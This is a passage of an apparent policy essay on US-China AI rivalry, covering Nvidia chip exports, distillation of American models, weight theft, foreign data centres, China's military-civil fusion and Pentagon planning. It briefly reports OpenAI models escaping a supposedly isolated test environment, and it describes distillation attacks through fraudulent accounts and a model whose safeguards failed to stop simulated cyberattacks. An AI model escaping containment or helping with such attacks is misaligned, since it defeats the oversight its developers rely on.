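Critics think Nvidia is confusing its own interest with the country's. Robert Spalding, a retired Air Force general, told CBN that an American company driven by profit will tend to do what China wants if it can get away with it (*Nvidia CEO Resigns as Spying Scandal Shows China Intends to Win*). His point about motive doesn't show that Huang is wrong. The critics' better argument is that Huawei may be short of production capacity, which the American limits on equipment and memory are meant to restrict. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's exports add to China's compute without taking away Huawei's customers.

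Which side is right therefore depends on why Huawei doesn't sell more chips. Beijing has had to press companies to buy domestic chips, which suggests that many would still choose Nvidia and that Huawei needs their business. But China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before 2022, so it might have supported Huawei whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell.

The argument that Nvidia needs revenue from China to fund its next generation of chips has weakened. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's sales, about 8%, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data centre revenue next year. Colette Kress, who was running the company at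 the time, replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If she is right, Nvidia can fund its next generation without China, and each chip it sells there is one that another customer goes without. The argument would be much stronger in a slump, when Nvidia had chips to spare.

The two sides also disagree about timing. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes the original controls as a bet that AI would soon be able to improve itself. A lead of a few years might then become permanent, even if China eventually built its own chips. Otherwise, the United States would have helped to create a competitor for little gain. Farrell thought in 2025 that the bet was failing, partly because prominent supporters had begun to doubt that such systems were close. The leaders of several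 American developers have since asked governments to prepare for automated AI research, which weakens that part of his evidence. He and Abraham Newman also warn that the United States is no longer the only country that can cut off essential supplies, and this argument has held up better. China controls minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In November 2026 Beijing extended a pause on its own limits on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, but it could end the pause if Washington goes further.

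### The president and the chief executive

American chip policy has depended heavily on the relationship between Huang and Trump. Huang's lobbying helped win the H200 decision, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also pushed for looser rules. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports that American officials suspected a Chinese businesswoman of gathering information for Beijing. He had reportedly had an affair with her, and she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* notes that no public investigation has established the claim, and that there is no public evidence that Huang knowingly took part or that Nvidia lost any secrets. China denies the claim.

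Nvidia's chairman said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board reinstated him, after Trump had called for his return and Vice President Vance had reportedly argued the case to directors. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct, and that Trump told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance. Congressional committees are still investigating whether chips were diverted to China.

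The president wanted the sales too, and he pressed a private company to restore the executive who had argued for them. This differs from the usual worry, that a company will sell to a rival against its government's wishes. Other parts of the government disagreed with the president. The bureau's announcement of the November rule described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

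### Published models

Companies have several commercial reasons to publish their weights. Meta, which made the practice common in the United States, earns its money from advertising, so giving away a model cost it few sales and hurt companies that charged for theirs. Outside programmers improve a published model and build products around it. Some customers want a model they can run on their own computers. This matters to Chinese developers, because many foreign businesses don't want to send their data to China.

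Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. American companies therefore give China less technology through publication than they once did, and they get some help from Chinese models. According to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

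Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A rough calculation from tests of Kimi K3 gives a similar gap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding that the best public models became nearly six times better at a simulated network attack in 18 months, so their score doubled about every seven months. At that rate, Kimi K3, which completed 17 steps of a similar attack, is about five months behind the leading American models, which completed 28.5. The true gap could be larger, because the test had only 32 steps, which left the best models little room to score higher.

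A five-month gap matters little to a company that wants to process invoices. In the simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the strongest closed models completed every step six or seven times in ten, and Kimi K3 did so once in ten. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt has an independent one in ten chance of success, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. A full attempt in the earlier British tests cost about £65. Current models generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which makes repeated attempts easier for defenders to notice. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

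### Training on another model's answers

A closed model's answers can help a rival train its own model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are especially useful when they include the reasoning. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers and linked Alibaba alone to 151 million exchanges, according to a second-hand summary,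 ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

That month the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and judged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The firms reached American models through cloud providers, resellers that hide their customers' identities, and premium subscriptions that teams of programmers shared.

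China rejects the accusations, and the accusers have their own interests. Anthropic has long supported export restrictions, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, and restrictions on Chinese competitors would help its business. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The agencies' statement makes it harder to dismiss the reports as marketing. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved, and a developer still needs chips and skilled researchers to use the answers.

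Companies have a direct reason to prevent distillation, since a cheap copy takes their customers. They can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but they can't check all of their millions of customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms also buy records of conversations that other people had with a model through legitimate accounts. The only complete defence is not to sell access, which would end the business. Distillation can't begin until the developer makes a model available, so it is better for catching up than for overtaking.

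### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, perhaps before its developer had released it. The known cases are less serious. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. Counting only cases that were discovered and reported, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has recorded 224 cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, more than half of which targeted commercial technology.

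RAND's 2024 study, the source of the five security levels that Belfield uses, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop criminal groups, but did not claim they would stop the most capable states. Developers reveal little about their defences, so outsiders can't tell how much has changed since. The accidents of 2026 are a reason for concern, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated, and a spy would look for the same kind of mistake.

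A company might spend too little on protecting its technology from theft because it doesn't bear the country's share of the loss. Suppose a security programme costs $300 million and cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the programme saves it $200 million on average, which is less than the programme's price. If the theft would also cost the country $20 billion in military advantage, the programme is worth $2.2 billion to the company and the country together. Strict security also slows research, which is another disadvantage for a company in a race. A government could require the protection or pay for part of it.

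The AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration never enforced the requirement and formally cancelled it in November 2026. Licensing wouldn't have prevented theft, but it would have given officials a regular say over which foreign data centres held the weights.

### Data centres abroad

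Companies build data centres where they can find power, land and money. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the Malaysian capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese firms. He also described ByteDance as one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

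A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train a model there and send the weights home over the internet. Renting gives the United States more control than exporting does, because the chips stay outside China and Washington can cut off the supply of new ones, but the Chinese company still gets the trained model it wanted. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from foreign data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, and that Nvidia's largest systems weighed almost two tons. But heavy systems can still be shipped under false paperwork, and the Commerce Department has since investigated Megaspeed over possible smuggling,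 which the company denies.

Until November the US government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the government's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity isn't shipping anything to the user. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China. To continue, data centres that already provide that much must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Shipping the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, though American companies that file monthly reports are exempt.

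The BIS rule's threshold equals about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the January terms, an approved Chinese company could have bought 75,000, a hundred times as many. Both required licences, but it is strange for Washington to look so closely at chips it can still cut off after it was willing to send far more into China. The rule may also face a legal challenge because the Commerce Department had supported the House's bill on remote access.

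Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 opened the way for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy more of Nvidia's best technology, according to Insider.gr's *Nvidia*. Under the Stargate UAE plan, announced that month, several parties share control of a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle run it, Washington licenses the chips, and the Emirati government controls the land and electricity. If the two governments fell out, the Emirates could seize the site, while Washington could only stop supplying new chips and support. The chips would become outdated within a few years, but anybody who took the site could immediately copy any model weights stored there that the operators had not protected well. The main benefit for the United States is that Gulf money goes to American suppliers rather than Huawei.

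### Weighing the routes

| Route | What a Chinese developer gains | Company and state interests | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Compute at home | Nvidia gains; officials disagree among themselves | How many licensed chips work in mainland China, and whether Huawei loses sales when Nvidia gains them |
| Renting chips abroad | Compute that Washington can restrict | Data centre owners gain; the state bears the security risk | How much compute each data centre sells to Chinese-owned firms |
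| Published models | A free model, usually some months old | The publisher may gain, but so does every rival | How much Chinese developers use American open-weight models |
| Training on answers | Some of a newer model's skills | Company and state both lose | Two matching models, one trained with copied answers and one without |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, even before release | Both lose, but the state may lose much more | Independent attempts to break into developers' systems |

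On present evidence, renting chips matters more than buying them, since licensed sales were small and have stopped. Distillation is the best-documented way that capabilities leak from model developers, although nobody outside the companies can measure its effect. Theft of model weights could do the most damage, but there is little public evidence that it has happened. Much of the American advantage rests on compute, so routes that give China more chips or reduce the number it needs are more dangerous than those that only save it money.

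Companies' commercial interests conflict with one another. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, while Anthropic wants its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips and no access to its models. Each can describe its position as the national interest, and officials can find a large company to support whichever policy they choose. Anthropic's interest is closer to the state's on preventing theft and copying, but it would also benefit from controls stricter than security requires.

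Basic figures on compute are unreliable. CBN reports that the United States has nearly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and 30 to 40 times as much as China, which would leave China with about 2%. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90%. If the American share is 75%, China has 15% and the American lead is only fivefold. A chip shipment would matter much more to China if it had 2% of the world's compute than if it had 15%. The licence applications and monthly reports that the November rule requires could improve the figures, if the department publishes totals.

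Nvidia's withdrawal from China will also test Huang's theory that American sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If Huawei's sales now grow only as fast as its factories can expand, a shortage of chips was holding it back and the controls did little to help it. If Chinese developers instead move to Huawei's chips and software in large numbers while Huawei has capacity to spare, Huang was right. The test may be short, because Trump suggested in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Nvidia could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

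## Whether China's closer ties between party and companies give it an advantage

Chinese internet companies held back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips on Beijing's advice. American officials have no equally quiet way to direct Google or Amazon. Segal writes that the Chinese Communist Party is in command, sets long-term strategy and channels private companies' energy towards the government's goals. He accepts that companies and the state don't always want the same things, but he thinks their stable relationship gives China a competitive advantage. In the United States, by contrast, the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers ended up in court.

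The evidence that the party can direct companies is strong, but it is much harder to show that party direction has given China better AI or a better-equipped military.

### How the party steers companies

The best-known instrument is military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It grew out of a 1978 policy under which Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to sell civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made fusion a national strategy with its own central commission. Xi mainly wants technology to move the other way, from civilian companies to the PLA. To help, officials have put military tenders online, simplified some of the licences that suppliers need, and set up industrial parks and research centres.

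The party's rules call for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law obliges firms to let these organisations operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board votes. In a private company it usually has no formal vote, but it passes on the party's wishes and keeps officials informed about the business. According to the party's own figures, 73% of private companies had such organisations at the end of 2017, though that doesn't show how much influence they had.

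Sometimes the state buys a very small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 1% shareholder would normally have almost no say. The state paid very little for the board seat, and private investors continued to provide nearly all the funding.

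Guidance funds steer investment toward industries that officials want to develop. The government puts in part of the money, other investors add theirs, and a manager buys stakes in those industries. More than 35 funds for military-civil fusion have opened since 2015, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion, according to Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The planned total is a poor guide to what the funds achieve. There is some evidence that they spend less than they raise or overstate how much they have raised, and some may return money to the state-owned arms industry.

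A 2017 Chinese law also requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. Kania and Laskai argue that the party doesn't need a law to make a company hand over technology. They found that military-civil fusion relied more on incentives than on coercion, because officials can't order engineers at separate organisations to work well together the way they can demand a file.

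### From slogan to practice

Kania and Laskai wrote their study because American officials had begun to treat fusion as if China had already achieved it. They found that only a small proportion of private companies worked on defence projects. Those that wanted to had trouble with licences and secrecy requirements, and many others could earn more from ordinary customers. State-owned arms companies protected their monopolies, and Xi had largely given up trying to reform them. Because earlier versions of the policy had made little progress, Kania and Laskai took the leadership's constant attention to fusion as a sign of weakness. They noted that Chinese experts regarded the United States as having the highest level of fusion. The PLA had copied the prize competitions of the Pentagon agency DARPA and opened an office in Shenzhen to find useful commercial technology.

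Two years later, in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission titled *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) put more weight on the policy. She called it a "consequential component" of China's plan to catch up with and surpass the United States, especially in fields such as AI, robotics and space, where the American lead was not assured. Her two positions are compatible because a policy can be important to a government before it has worked.

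Beijing has since become quieter about fusion. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) argues that officials stopped using the phrase because it annoyed Washington, but kept pursuing the strategy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the reasons for the change are unclear but agree that the goals are the same. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes a broader policy called National Strategic Integration, which aims to join civilian and military systems across much of the economy. He calls it opaque and still in its infancy. The PLA's purchases are therefore a better guide than official language to how far fusion has gone.

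### Who wins the military's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, then checked some of the results by hand. The contracts included drones, translation software and logistics systems. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one. The table covers the 338 that won two or more after the researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations.

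| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Published value | Average contract | Contracts with no published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The 410 is calculated from the other figures in its row. Companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts, but state-owned companies received about 63% of the money. The biggest winners were organisations that had supplied the PLA for decades, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 contracts and the China Electronics Technology Group with 90. iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win 20 or more.

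Even iFlytek Digital is not clearly independent. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped the government build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek's executives appear to have kept control after the sale. Many other companies in the middle row almost certainly have unreported ties to the state.

This is still a more varied group of suppliers than Kania and Laskai described in 2021. Two-thirds of the companies without declared state ownership were founded after 2010, and many of them advertise dual-use products. McFaul and colleagues say they can't tell whether the fusion policy caused the change. New companies may have noticed that a military with a growing budget was buying what they already made.

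McFaul and colleagues also found that the three groups won a similar share of the contracts they bid for, between 61% and 63%, which they take as a sign of real competition. This is weak evidence, because each notice lists only the three best bids and the comparison covers only organisations that won at least twice. Of the 3,789 organisations that submitted a bid, 2,229 never won. If most of the organisations that never won were private newcomers, the groups' real success rates would be much further apart.

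The PLA's tenders suggest that it has to attract suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found them strikingly explicit about sensitive needs, including tools for facial recognition and for making and detecting deepfakes, probably because the PLA wants to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. If it could easily order the right company to help, it would have less reason to show its rivals what it lacks. Buying from newcomers also brings ordinary problems. The PLA barred 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan that had won some of its largest contracts for systems based on DeepSeek's models, from bidding for a year for submitting false documents.

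The published Chinese contract values total only $535.5 million over two years, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million. This comparison favors the United States, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese total leaves out classified contracts and about a quarter of the published ones. But these figures give no evidence that closer ties have brought the PLA more frontier AI than the Pentagon gets from companies it doesn't direct.

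### The campaign of 2020–22

The party used its power over technology companies most forcefully between late 2020 and 2022. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped a share sale by his payments company, Ant Group, two days before it was due to be completed. It would have been the largest in history. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position and removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. They also barred companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, which destroyed most of a large industry within weeks.

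The campaign is a rough test of whether the coupling of party and companies is as stable as Segal believes. If investors had trusted the party's long-term strategy, a few penalties should not have changed their view of the whole sector. But Alibaba's New York shares fell 80%, from about $317 in late October 2020 to about $63 two years later. IT Juzi, a Chinese company that tracks start-ups, counted 51,302 new ones in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023.

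Neither figure measures the effect of the campaign alone. Meta's shares also lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, though no government was running a campaign against it. Rising interest rates hurt technology companies everywhere. China also had long pandemic lockdowns and a property slump, and the United States was threatening to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. The number of new start-ups began to fall two years before the campaign, and databases often add young companies late, which makes recent years look worse than they were.

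Venture investment in China rose during the campaign, from about $87 billion in 2020 to a record of about $131 billion in 2021, then fell sharply in 2022. Much of the new money went to chips, biotechnology and other industries the government favoured. Supporters of Chinese-style direction can argue, perhaps partly rightly, that the party frightened investors away from shopping apps and towards technology that matters more for national power. But American restrictions on Huawei and other companies had already given investors a good reason to back Chinese chipmakers. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need a similar industry that faced the same restrictions without the campaign, and none exists.

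The campaign does show that the party's authority can be stable while its treatment of companies is not. American companies have also had sudden shocks, but Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win one of its two cases, whereas Ant had no realistic prospect of winning in a Chinese court. Kania and Laskai thought the rule of law gave the United States an advantage, because companies could innovate without fearing that officials would intrude or that a state-owned rival would take their technology. That advantage depends on officials' willingness to obey the courts. Chinese leaders apparently saw that their own companies' insecurity was a problem. In April 2025 China passed a law promising private companies stronger protection of their rights, according to The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy.

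### DeepSeek before and after the state took an interest

DeepSeek, China's best-known frontier developer, owed little to these instruments when it started. Liang Wenfeng ran High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. The fund bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American controls of October 2022, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its research. Liang said he wanted to build AGI, and he could pursue that without persuading a ministry or a venture capitalist. In this respect DeepSeek resembled the American developers more than the state-owned companies that win the PLA's largest contracts.

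The state's interest became obvious in January 2025, when Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. In February he and other business leaders, including Jack Ma, met Xi. Local governments, state-owned companies and hospitals installed DeepSeek's models within weeks. The Wire China reports that the government responded to the success of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, by pushing harder for businesses to adopt AI through a programme called AI+. It had seen no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The state therefore helped most after the technical breakthrough, by spreading the result. If Jeffrey Ding is right that diffusion matters more than invention, this may be the most useful thing the party's authority can do, though ordering a hospital to install a model doesn't ensure that its doctors use it well.

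State attention also seems to have had drawbacks. Press reports in 2025 said that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel, that officials had urged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that doing so had caused technical problems and a delay. The company did not confirm these reports. If they are accurate, the state limited a successful developer's freedom to hire, travel and choose its equipment in order to pursue goals that mattered more to the state than to DeepSeek.

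The PLA's use of DeepSeek is well documented, but it is weaker evidence of close ties between the party and the company than it appears. An American official said in 2025 that PLA procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The Washington Times (2025) describes research by Strider, an intelligence company, on an underwater data centre off Hainan that supports systems based on DeepSeek's models. The site has links to the Chinese military, and the United States has sanctioned some of the companies involved. But DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so the PLA can use them without the company's help. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted a model that Meta published, and this was not taken as evidence that Meta was working for the PLA.

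Researchers disagree about whether Beijing shares Liang's ambition to build AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into widely used products. In this account, spreading today's AI and pursuing AGI are parts of one plan. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* objects that the Chinese phrase translated as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that much of the evidence fits this second meaning better. It adds that the term did not come up when Xi led a study session for the party's senior leaders in April 2025. If the objection is right, the company that brought China closest to the American frontier, DeepSeek, was pursuing its owner's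 goal and not one set by the state.

### How Chinese strategists see American companies

American companies' independence has less value abroad if rivals don't believe in it. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese academic articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers and policy analysts. Interest was slight until 2015 and then grew quickly, partly because of the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy to keep America's military lead through new technology. Another reason was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016.

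AlphaGo was a civilian project by DeepMind, a company based in London, but the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles is about its military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote the article, warned elsewhere that a military that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because it might not have time during a war. The White House published two AI plans in 2016, and China released a national plan with similar goals the next year. Most of the writers thought the PLA was behind the Americans and wanted the state to do more.

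*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 dissertation by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities", with DeepMind as the main example. Patell and Guest warn that a rival could believe American companies and the state were closely linked even if they weren't. Google's history shows how wrong such a belief can be, since its employees were forcing it out of a Pentagon drone project in 2018 while PLA officers were studying its research as a threat.

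This kind of mistake could make a war more likely. Patell and Guest model a rival that must decide whether to attack before the United States gains an overwhelming advantage from AI. The rival loses *c* if it goes to war now, and a larger amount, *V*, if it waits and the United States later uses the advantage against it. If the United States promises restraint but the rival thinks there is a chance *p* that American leaders will change their minds, waiting carries an expected loss of *pV*, so the rival holds back only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*. If *V* is five times *c*, the rival attacks once it puts *p* above 20%. A company that could refuse to help might lower *p*, but only if the rival believed the refusal would matter. The company's independence would not reassure a rival that regards it as part of the state.

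The 140 articles are limited evidence of what Beijing thinks, because they are public, don't state official policy, and stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared. People who write about military AI also tend to believe in it. Only a few writers urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Officers and engineers may also exaggerate American progress to win funding for their own work, as their American counterparts may do with Chinese progress.

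The United States and China each seem to overestimate how well the other coordinates its companies. American commentators often describe Chinese AI policy as a single plan run from the top and call for a "whole-of-nation" response, while Chinese defence experts have admired how the United States integrates its civilian and military industries. People in both countries can then cite the other's supposed unity to argue for more state control at home.

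### Testing the claim

The most direct test of Segal's claim would be to measure how long each military takes to put a new commercial model into regular use. American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, about a year after its public release. A comparable Chinese date would have to come from military units, because a signed contract doesn't show that soldiers use the product. Researchers could use contract data to check whether fusion is growing by tracking the share of money, rather than the number of contracts, that goes to companies outside the state sector. In the 2023–24 figures, those companies received about 26% of the money that went to repeat winners. Classified contracts, which outsiders may never see, could change the answer.

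Researchers will be able to measure the effect of the party's interventions on private investment more easily next time if they choose a comparison industry in advance and start their data several years before the penalties. DeepSeek also offers a useful comparison. If developers with state money and state-chosen chips overtake those that still choose their own chips, state direction will look like an advantage in building AI as well as in spreading it.

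Chinese perceptions may be the easiest part to test. The Anthropic dispute gave Chinese strategists unusually clear evidence that an American developer can refuse its own military, though the Pentagon soon found other suppliers. A study of Chinese military writing since February 2026 could show whether the writers noticed Anthropic's refusal or only that the Pentagon replaced the company.

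## Whether governments can plan around technology they do not control

The Chinese state took a close interest in DeepSeek only after the company's technical breakthrough, so even Beijing's planners were reacting to the company's timetable. American officials have the same problem with more companies and less authority over them. When the Air Force chose chips for the Minuteman II missile, it knew what they had to do and roughly when it would need them, because it had set the requirements. Companies now set the requirements and schedule for frontier AI. Defence planners may not learn what a model can do until it is nearly ready, they can't choose the release date, and they can't be sure that the supplier will still sell to them in a war.

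Anthropic's Mythos shows how little notice a government may get. In April 2026 an early version found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration argued for weeks about its response. Trump postponed one order on the day he was due to sign it, then signed a revised version on 2 June. Anthropic announced the same day that it was extending access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Officials finished the testing rules in August, four months after Anthropic made the model's abilities public.

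Governments were once well ahead of companies in some of these fields. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) and IBM knew of a method of attacking ciphers that academic researchers didn't publish until about 1990. In December 2026, by contrast, the White House commented on cryptographic discoveries that AI companies had made. CNA quotes the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they concern encryption now in use. The NSA may have made the same discoveries privately, but it can't decide when a company publishes, and the armed forces would need years to replace their encryption.

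*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares relying on another country's AI to relying on its airfields or borrowed aircraft carriers, because the owner can withdraw them. The paper is about foreign suppliers, but the Pentagon lost a domestic one after a dispute with Anthropic. A company could also withdraw a model after a serious accident, even if the armed forces were using it.

### Two years in the Pentagon's budget

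The Pentagon plans its spending through a process that dates from the 1960s. The armed forces propose programmes, the defence secretary's staff reviews them, and the president sends a budget to Congress, which votes on it. Officials who want money for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, have to start work around the end of 2026, about two years ahead. Congress often passes the budget late, and the temporary funding it approves in the meantime usually can't be used to start new programmes.

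METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete on its own with 50% success. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a stricter version, which requires 80% success, was doubling about every four months.

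If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in 24 months. If an official plans around a model that can do one hour of work, the best models will be able to do tasks of 64 hours, or about eight working days, by the time the money arrives. An official who planned for a model that summarises a report might then be buying one that can do much of an analyst's job for a week, which would need different supervision, security and staff training.

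The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in task length | What a one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 8 | About 290 times | Seven weeks of work |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | Eight working days |
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 times | A day and a half |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 times | Half a day |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months since 2019. The 12-month rate is hypothetical and shows what a slowdown would mean.

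Planners can't tell which row is right, because the tests can't reliably measure the newest models. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could say only that an early version of Mythos had reached at least 16 hours. Progress could therefore have sped up or slowed down without anyone measuring the change. The tasks are also mostly software work, and a model that fails half the time is unsuitable for most military jobs, so being able to do tasks 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as useful to an army.

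Given this uncertainty, it makes much more sense to spend long-term money on things that stay useful in every case, such as secure networks, well-organised data, and staff who can test any model, than to write a particular model into a two-year plan. The Pentagon can also sign contracts faster. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people who run AI companies. They found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules, and they wanted agreements that were quick to sign and easy to change. The Pentagon already has legal authority for such agreements, known as other transactions, but officials still need money for them. Bowne recommended that the government study how its budget system affects its ability to attract these companies.

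### What Washington learns, and when

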